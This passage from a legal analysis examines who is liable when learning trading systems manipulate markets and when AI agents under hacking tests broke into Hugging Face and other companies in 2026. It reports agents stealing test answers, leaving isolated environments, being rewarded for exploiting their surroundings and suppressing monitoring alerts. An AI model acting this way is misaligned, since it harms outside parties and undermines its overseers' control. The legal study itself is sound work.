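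The only offers left came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written software that needed a price even when the order book was empty, so he had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

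Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. The two computers had made the contract by themselves, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five chose the programmer's, reasoning that B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output) and so did only what its programmer had set it to do. They therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from that mistake.

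The majority considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the code and anything that he, or whoever ran the program, learned before the trades. Otherwise a person could discover an error and profit from it by leaving the software running. But Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect his company in unusual conditions, and he didn't know about the fault in Quoine's system until the morning after the trades. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost the claim for breach of contract.

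Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening at the time would have thought. The answer was easy, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have let Quoine cancel the trades unless someone else had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. The majority thought it artificial to imagine people negotiating when both sides had chosen to trade without them.

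The majority's approach becomes much harder to apply if the system learns after deployment. Suppose B2C2's software had no fallback price but had found by trial and error that asking for 10 bitcoin in an empty market occasionally paid very well. Boonen would not have chosen the price, so he would have had no reason for it. Unless somebody had noticed the pattern before the trades, no one would have had the relevant knowledge, and B2C2 would have a stronger case for keeping the money than if a person had thought about the price.

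The trial judge had foreseen this difficulty and expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses this problem in systems that can respond differently to the same input and that operate without human supervision. But determinism is an imperfect dividing line, because a trained neural network can give the same output for the same input every time and still follow a strategy that no programmer selected. It seems more useful to ask whether a person chose the response.

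Mance's test does not depend on how the system arrived at its price, so it would work equally well for a learned system. Its result is less certain in ordinary cases, since a price 250 times the market rate is an obvious error but one 20 percent above it may not be. The test also suits contract law, where the remedy is to undo a bargain, far better than criminal law, where knowledge a defendant would have had if awake cannot make him guilty.

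### Systems that learn to manipulate

Several researchers have tested whether a trading system can discover manipulation by itself. An early paper, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof, but its system chose among manipulative actions that the researchers had already defined.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, left the system more to discover on its own. He built a simulated stock market with about 1,000 simple traders and ten high-frequency traders that predicted prices from the order book. He then added a Q-learning system and rewarded it for profit after small transaction costs. Nothing in the reward favoured spoofing. One version of the system could only buy, sell or wait, while another could also place orders slightly below the market price and cancel or renew them.

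Byrd trained a detector to recognise spoofing, using orders from a spoofer he had hand-coded. It scored each sequence of 20 actions from 0 to 1. He used the scores to discourage spoofing in two ways. One multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.75 counted as only $250. The other made suspicious actions less likely to be chosen.

| Version of the system | Average daily profit | Spoofing score | Average daily loss of a high-frequency trader |
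|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Can also place and cancel orders | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| The same, with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| The same, with suspicious actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

(The last column leaves out the fastest of the high-frequency traders.) The second version had learned to spoof. The simple traders gained from the spoofing, probably because the high-frequency traders had been exploiting them and no longer could.

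Byrd concludes that the versions discouraged from spoofing made respectable profits without it. The last column gives some reason to doubt this, because those versions still cost each high-frequency trader nearly fifty times as much as the version that could not cancel orders. They may have found honest uses for cancelling orders, or they may have learned a form of manipulation that the detector did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour the detector can recognise. He also points to CFTC guidance that "reckless trading, practices, or conduct" is not spoofing, which may mean that a firm whose system learned to spoof by accident would not have broken the rule against spoofing.

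*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a trading agent similar to Bathaee's imaginary trading system with a Twitter account. The agent also controlled a language model that posted to a social media feed which other simulated traders read. It learned to raise its profits by changing the sentiment of the posts.

The evidence is weaker for pump-and-dump trading, in which a trader buys to push a price up and then sells. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulates a market in which an order of size *v* moves the price permanently in proportion to *v*<sup>0.1</sup>. Twenty purchases of one unit each raise the price by 20 steps, while a single sale of 20 units lowers it by only 20<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.35 steps. Large orders also get worse prices, which limits the profit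 from this difference.

After 500 practice rounds, the researchers' system had learned to buy for 20 periods and sell everything in the last, which was profitable at moderate volatility. This pattern was partly a result of the reward, which gave the system credit for buying. When the researchers reversed the sign of that credit, the system sold first instead. At the volatility they had estimated from Microsoft's share price, no method they tried made a statistically significant profit, even with full knowledge of how the market worked.

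All these markets are simplified, and in Byrd's market the victims could not learn to ignore false orders. The experiments make it hard for a trading firm to claim that nobody could have foreseen an algorithm learning to manipulate a market, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens on real exchanges.

### Trading systems that hold back

Trading systems can also make excessive profits by trading less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) studied reinforcement-learning systems that trade on private information about an asset's value.

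An example with invented numbers shows how such traders can gain by colluding. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8 and each earns $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18,000. But a trader who bought 4,500 while the other kept to 3,000 would earn $20,250, so each has an incentive to buy more. If both keep to 3,000, the price reflects less of what they know, and everyone who relies on it is worse informed.

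Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that their systems learned to trade cautiously without communicating, and they identified two mechanisms. In the first, which they call "artificial intelligence", a system trades cautiously until an unusual price movement suggests that another trader has traded too much, and then trades aggressively as a punishment. This resembles the retaliation in the product-price experiments. The mechanism works only if there is little random trading, because otherwise the systems cannot distinguish a rival's aggressive trading from chance.

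The second mechanism, which they call artificial stupidity, can operate when much of the trading is random. Suppose an aggressive order is equally likely to make $30 or lose $10, for an average gain of $10, while a cautious order always earns $8. Half of all systems lose money the first time they try the aggressive order. A system that gives this one result too much weight stops trying the order and never corrects its estimate. A system that was lucky keeps trying it, so its estimate falls back towards $10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and systems that learn in the same way all become too cautious.

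Neither mechanism fits the American rules well. There is no agreement for competition law to prohibit, and a system that holds back places no false orders. The second mechanism also involves no strategy towards the other traders, so a counterfactual test would find no intent.

### The European approach

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, relies less on intent. Under Article 12, an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an artificial price. The article expressly covers algorithmic trading and cancelled orders. Traders have a defence if they acted for legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. For companies, the maximum fine must be at least €15 million or 15 percent of annual turnover. A separate directive requires member states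 to criminalise manipulation only when it is intentional and serious.

American civil law also has rules whose violation is easier to prove than spoofing. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits manipulative or deceptive schemes that are intentional or reckless, and most federal appeals courts treat recklessness as a sufficient mental state under the securities rule the SEC used against Athena. The table shows how the rules might apply to a system that has learned to spoof.

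| Rule | The owner saw the pattern and let it run | The owner never noticed |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Arguable, because he knew of the cancellations but may not have wanted them | Probably not liable |
| US rules on deceptive schemes | Probably liable | Liable only if he was reckless |
| EU ban on misleading signals | Probably liable | Possibly liable |
| Rules requiring adequate controls | Liable if the controls were inadequate | Liable if the controls were inadequate |

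Intent still plays some part in the European test. A large order signals that somebody wants to trade, which is misleading only if nobody does. A regulator would have to consider what a human trader wanted, but for an optimizer it could check whether the system cancelled its orders whenever they were about to trade, as Coscia's did. That pattern would show that the signal was false even if no person had thought about it. Some member states also require fault before they impose a fine, so an owner who took proper care might still avoid one.

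The European approach risks penalising honest traders who cancel orders because the market has moved. Liability therefore depends heavily on how regulators interpret the defence of legitimate reasons. It is unclear whether "the system was maximising profit" could count as a legitimate reason. It should not, since a human spoofer could offer the same excuse.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In most recent American cases, the people charged chose the strategy themselves. In September 2025 the CFTC fined Brett Falloon and his company $200,000 for spoofing in stock-index futures in 2022 and banned him from trading for a year (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing*, 2025).

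Even when people designed a trading strategy, a jury may not agree on whether it was a crime. Prosecutors accused two brothers, James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, of using a 12-second transaction on the Ethereum network to steal about $25 million in cryptocurrency. The defence called it aggressive but legitimate trading. The jurors could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*.

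The SEC has meanwhile become less active. Cahill's *SEC Enforcement 2025 in Review* describes a "back-to-basics" approach under which the SEC dismissed several cases in the 2025 fiscal year, many of them about controls or registration. The SEC also created a task force on international market manipulation. If it gives less attention to controls, it will lose some of its best opportunities to address harm that nobody intended. No American regulator appears to have brought a case over manipulation that a system learned without being instructed to.

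### Yadav's objection to every standard

Yesha Yadav, an American law professor, argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that none of the usual standards of liability fits automated trading. Intent is hard to prove when an algorithm responds to events that its designers did not foresee. Negligence requires a standard of care, but small errors are routine in fast markets, and a court may struggle to decide which ones a careful firm would have prevented. Strict liability requires no proof of intent or carelessness, but it makes firms pay for errors they could not have avoided. Because one firm's error can spread through other firms' algorithms, the losses could far exceed the firm's value.

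Intent is hardest to prove when a trading system learns its own strategy. Michael Coscia's conviction for spoofing shows that prosecutors can prove intent by ordinary methods when someone ordered the strategy, but they would have much less evidence if nobody had.

The argument about negligence is less convincing. Knight shows that regulators can require particular precautions, such as comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, without defining reasonable care in general. They could also require a firm to test a learning system in a simulated market and to investigate the system if it fills 35 percent of its small orders and almost none of its large ones. Such rules would still miss forms of manipulation that nobody has thought to test for.

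Yadav is right that full strict liability could be ruinous, and it might drive away firms that make markets cheaper for everyone else. This objection applies to making firms pay for other people's losses. A regulator could instead require a firm to give up what its system earned from manipulation, whether or not anyone was at fault. The firm would never owe more than it gained, and the system's owner would no longer profit from failing to look for manipulation. This would do little for victims whose losses were much larger than the gain, as in Byrd's simulation, so compensation would still depend on proving fault.

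## AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026

The experiments with trading systems used simulated markets, so nobody lost real money. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google later made similar disclosures about their own models. Broadly, the models had accessed outside systems while pursuing the tasks they were being tested on. A person who knowingly did the same would face an ordinary hacking charge, but nobody at these companies appears to have wanted the intrusions.

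### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026), the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and looked for the solutions on Hugging Face's servers. Their strategy for solving the test was to steal the answers. This is specification gaming, as in the boat race, except that it involved breaking into another company's computers. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intent, the agents probably intended the intrusion, since they would have had no reason to break in if they had already had the answers. Courts, however, will ask what people at OpenAI intended, knew or should have noticed.

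OpenAI deliberately ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting risky hacking, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. Without them, OpenAI depended much more on keeping the test environment isolated.

There had been signs that the isolation was unreliable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises OpenAI's August technical report. Around late May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious agent activity, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The intrusion at Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

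OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some were rewarded for it. One agent copied the answer to a task it was supposed to work out and was credited with success. OpenAI reported this after the intrusion, so the report is weak evidence of what anyone knew in July. It would be much stronger evidence against a developer that read it and kept rewarding such behaviour.

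Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed the intrusion. OpenAI said in its July statement that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Both accounts could be true if the team saw something odd in OpenAI's network but did not realise that another company was under attack. The timing matters because anyone who recognised the attack and left the agents running would have made a new, knowing choice to let it continue.

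### Misconfiguration at other companies

Anthropic's case looks more like an accident. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but it said a "misconfiguration" had left some test environments connected. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration after one of its models hacked another company, according to the Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

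Someone who wrongly believes that a test environment is sealed has not consciously disregarded the risk that it is open. Unless an employee noticed the error, a claimant could prove at most negligence in the original tests. But Anthropic found the intrusions only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records, and two of the three victims had not noticed them. A company that gives hacking tasks to capable models and doesn't promptly read the transcripts could be careless even if the misconfiguration was an easy mistake to make.

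The excuse also gets weaker with time. After July 2026, every large developer knew that models under test could reach outside systems, so a careful developer would check its connections before the next test.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. It protects almost any computer connected to the internet. These are the provisions closest to the facts:

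| Provision | Conduct | Result | Mental state for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | Obtaining information | None stated |
| (a)(4) | Knowing access without authorisation | Furthering a fraud and obtaining something of value | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending code or commands | Damage | Intent |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage | Recklessness |
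| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage and loss | None stated |

Several elements would be fairly easy to prove against OpenAI. Its agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers without authorisation. Because a program is legally a tool, a court could treat this as access by OpenAI. The agents also obtained information, including four private collections of code.

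Whether the agents caused damage is less certain. The statute defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, and copying a file may not impair either. But the agents also took full control of at least one machine, which is a better example of impaired integrity.

Cohen and colleagues argue that it could be reckless to give a very capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off and some connection to outside systems. The warnings in May and June strengthen that argument. Staff had seen agents get onto the internet, and they knew the agents were good at hacking because the tests were designed to measure it. If a defendant must foresee only the type of harm, not the exact strategy, unauthorised access to an outside computer was close to what staff had already seen.

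However, recklessness in section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant *intentionally* accessed the computer without authorisation. A company that is merely reckless about whether its agents will enter someone else's computer has not done so, however much damage the agents do. Sections 1030(a)(2) and (a)(5)(C) also require intentional access.

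Knowledge may not be enough either, because in 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the Act to focus on people who clearly intended to enter other people's files without permission. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that wilful blindness could help a prosecutor if a company avoided asking how its agents achieved their goals. But wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, so it fits provisions that require only knowing access, whereas (a)(4) also requires an intent to defraud.

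OpenAI's staff had no unlawful intention that a court could transfer to Hugging Face. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder. A prosecutor could try to apply that doctrine because OpenAI told its agents to break into computers, but those were test systems that it was entitled to attack. Its staff may have been reckless, but they did not intend to break into anyone else's computers.

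### *United States v. Morris*

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He wanted to show that the network's security was poor, and he tried to stop the program from overloading the machines it entered. He underestimated how often it would copy itself, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped working properly.

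Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that "intentionally" in the statute of the time applied only to the access. Morris had meant his program to enter computers he had no right to use, so his conviction stood even though he had not meant to disable them.

Cohen and colleagues treat the case as support for a charge over autonomous AI, because the program spread without further direction from its creator. The case does at least show that a defendant need not have picked the victim personally, since Morris did not choose each computer his program entered. If OpenAI had told its agents to break into any computers they could find, it could not have escaped liability by pointing out that no employee had mentioned Hugging Face.

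The analogy fails on the most important element, intent to gain access. Morris wanted his program to get into other people's computers and misjudged what would happen next, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents from leaving the test environment. *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, does not make someone liable for access he was trying to prevent either. A federal court in Georgia allowed a claim under the Act over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage to a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

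### Whether prosecutors would bring charges

The Justice Department's charging policy adds to the difficulty. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the policy, under which prosecutors must be able to show that the defendant knew, when he acted, why he had no right to enter the computer. In the Hugging Face case, this probably means showing that somebody at OpenAI knew, while the agents were still at work, that they were inside another company's computers.

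Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today."

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the opposing case at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI intrusions. The result, he said, would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

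His comparison is a good answer to the claim that the intrusions were harmless because software carried them out. It also fits Ayres and Balkin's argument that a company should not owe less care because it has replaced an employee with a program. But a human employee who broke into Hugging Face would have had a guilty mind, which a court could attribute to OpenAI under *respondeat superior*. The law recognises no state of mind in an AI agent, so prosecutors have none to attribute to the company. Ohm seems to accept this difficulty. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws in some cases, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

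Other lawyers think that repetition will solve the problem. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, developers know what their agents can do.

Knowing that something can happen is different from knowing that it will. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If those 80 incidents came from 100,000 test runs, a figure used here only for illustration, the chance of losing control in any one run would be one in 1,250, which is far from a practical certainty. But if the rate stayed the same and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident in the next 10,000 runs would be more than 99.9 percent. As with the haulier's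 loads, whether an incident was practically certain depends on whether a prosecutor charges one event or the whole programme. Some of the 80 incidents may also have involved only OpenAI's own systems. Kajunju's argument is therefore persuasive on recklessness and may support knowledge, but it does not show that anyone intended the access.

Alston & Bird wrote in July that intent would be hard to prove if an agent acted in a way nobody had anticipated, but that the analysis could change if the operator had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls. OpenAI had already said that it switched off some safeguards, and it disclosed the warnings in August. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments before they reduce safeguards, because the record can be a defence against an allegation of recklessness. The record can also hurt the company, since it proves that somebody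 noticed the risk. It helps only if the precautions it describes were reasonable and the staff took them.

Federal officials have shown little interest in prosecuting developers for accidents. FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that his department does not plan to regulate AI but will investigate anyone associated with it who breaks the criminal law. As of late September the FBI had not announced an investigation into the intrusions. President Trump signed an executive order in June directing the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but an executive order cannot change what prosecutors must prove under a statute.

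A federal prosecution of OpenAI therefore looks unlikely on the facts now public. Messages showing that an employee had recognised the attack and let it continue could change that.

### Civil claims

Anyone who suffers damage or loss because of a CFAA violation can also sue under section 1030(g). The claimant usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which may include the cost of responding to an intrusion. Hugging Face would probably meet this threshold easily, since its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing credentials, strengthening its defences and hiring outside forensic specialists.

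The standard of proof is lower in a civil case, but the claimant must still prove a violation of the Act, including intentional access. Hugging Face may not want to sue. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in July.

Alston & Bird discusses a civil case in which a court applied the ordinary rules on computer access to an AI agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of an AI-powered browser that shopped for customers using their Amazon accounts. The trial judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims, largely because the access continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. By July 2026 Perplexity had appealed, and the judge's order was on hold. The case supports treating an agent's access as the company's, but it is less useful on intent because Perplexity wanted its browser to enter those accounts.

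State law may be easier to use. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The suit relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer system (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Under this wording, knowledge is enough, and the defendant need not have entered the system itself.

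The nonprofit also relies on AB 316, the California law that prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. The warnings in May and June support part of this allegation, but they concerned earlier behaviour, not the entry into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

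### California's lawsuit and other investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November without using the hacking statutes. His main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and misled people about its testing. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

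These claims suit the facts better than a hacking charge does. To prove a nuisance, the state can focus on whether OpenAI's way of testing created an unreasonable danger, which Bonta says was foreseeable. It does not have to show that anyone wanted agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. For the second claim, the state can compare what OpenAI told the public about safety with what its staff had seen. New Mexico used a similar approach when it sued Meta over statements about the safety of its platforms.

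Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the developers, with some hesitation, to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. In his comparison the owner is at fault for being careless, but the traditional rule makes a tiger's owner liable even if the cage was securely locked. California's nuisance claim is closer to Nelson's comparison because the state alleges that precautions were missing.

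Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, surrender its profits from the practices he challenges, and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would total $200,000. They could be much larger if it counted every user OpenAI had misled. An order about testing would probably matter more than the fines to a company of OpenAI's size.

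OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes its spokesperson on the steps it has taken since July, including publishing reports and strengthening safeguards. Similar incidents at other companies are a poor defence to a claim of carelessness, since an entire industry can be careless. The improvements are more relevant to whether a judge still needs to order changes. Bonta, however, points to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

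Other states have opened inquiries. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and others asked it to preserve documents. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how several states jointly demanded information. The coalition alleges that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype never meant for release. The states will need claims that cover testing as well as products on the market.

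The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models for violating it negligently as well as intentionally, so the Commission would not have to prove that anyone intended an intrusion. But the Act exempts some research and testing before release, and a developer could argue that these tests are exempt.

Ohm told the Senate that the Federal Trade Commission could also act, using its power over unfair and deceptive practices. Voluntary promises would then carry some legal weight. At the White House on 29 September, AI company executives signed a statement of safety values, which President Trump called "morally binding". A company that publicly promised strong controls but did not have them could face a deception claim, even if nobody could enforce the promise itself.

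### The AI Agent Accountability Act

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the CFAA, the hacking law, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

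In that account, an operator would be liable if he knew that his agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. This combines two mental states oddly, because an AI agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense. It could mean that the operator must know the agent will probably hack something, or that the operator must himself be reckless in using it. Before introducing the bill, Hawley said users would be liable for reckless deployment, which favours the second reading.

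A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. Hawley had spoken of reckless design, which would require the developer to have noticed the risk. The difference matters for Anthropic and Meta because a misconfiguration that nobody noticed could be negligent but not reckless.

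| | CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Bill: operator | Bill: developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state for the access | Intent | Knowledge or recklessness, depending on the reading | Negligence about the agent's ability to hack |
| Other fault | Recklessness about damage | None reported | Failure to take reasonable precautions |

The bill would therefore remove the main obstacle to liability for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it certainly knew its models could hack. The case would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable, which a court could judge from how well the test environment was isolated and from the decision on 27 June, without considering the agents' goals. A developer also could not protect itself by failing to test for hacking ability, since it would be liable for what it should have known.

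The bill seems to go too far if it makes ordinary negligence a crime. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, but the *Model Penal Code* would require a gross departure from proper care before punishing someone who had not noticed a risk. Negligence is a reasonable basis for compensating a victim, but it would be fairer to require recklessness for imprisonment. Developers who publish their models for anyone to run could also object that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer cannot switch off the copies.

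Bailey raises a different objection, that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology neutral. He also doubts that amending the statute to cover such intrusions would necessarily help. A rule for AI agents alone would also treat similar conduct differently. Someone who carelessly let an ordinary self-copying program escape would still be liable only if he had intended the access, while an AI agent's developer could be guilty through carelessness alone. One justification for the difference is that an agent can find ways into computers that its developer never thought of, so proof of intended access will be missing much more often.

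Prosecutors could not use the bill to punish the intrusions of July 2026 even if Congress passed it, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The bill, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
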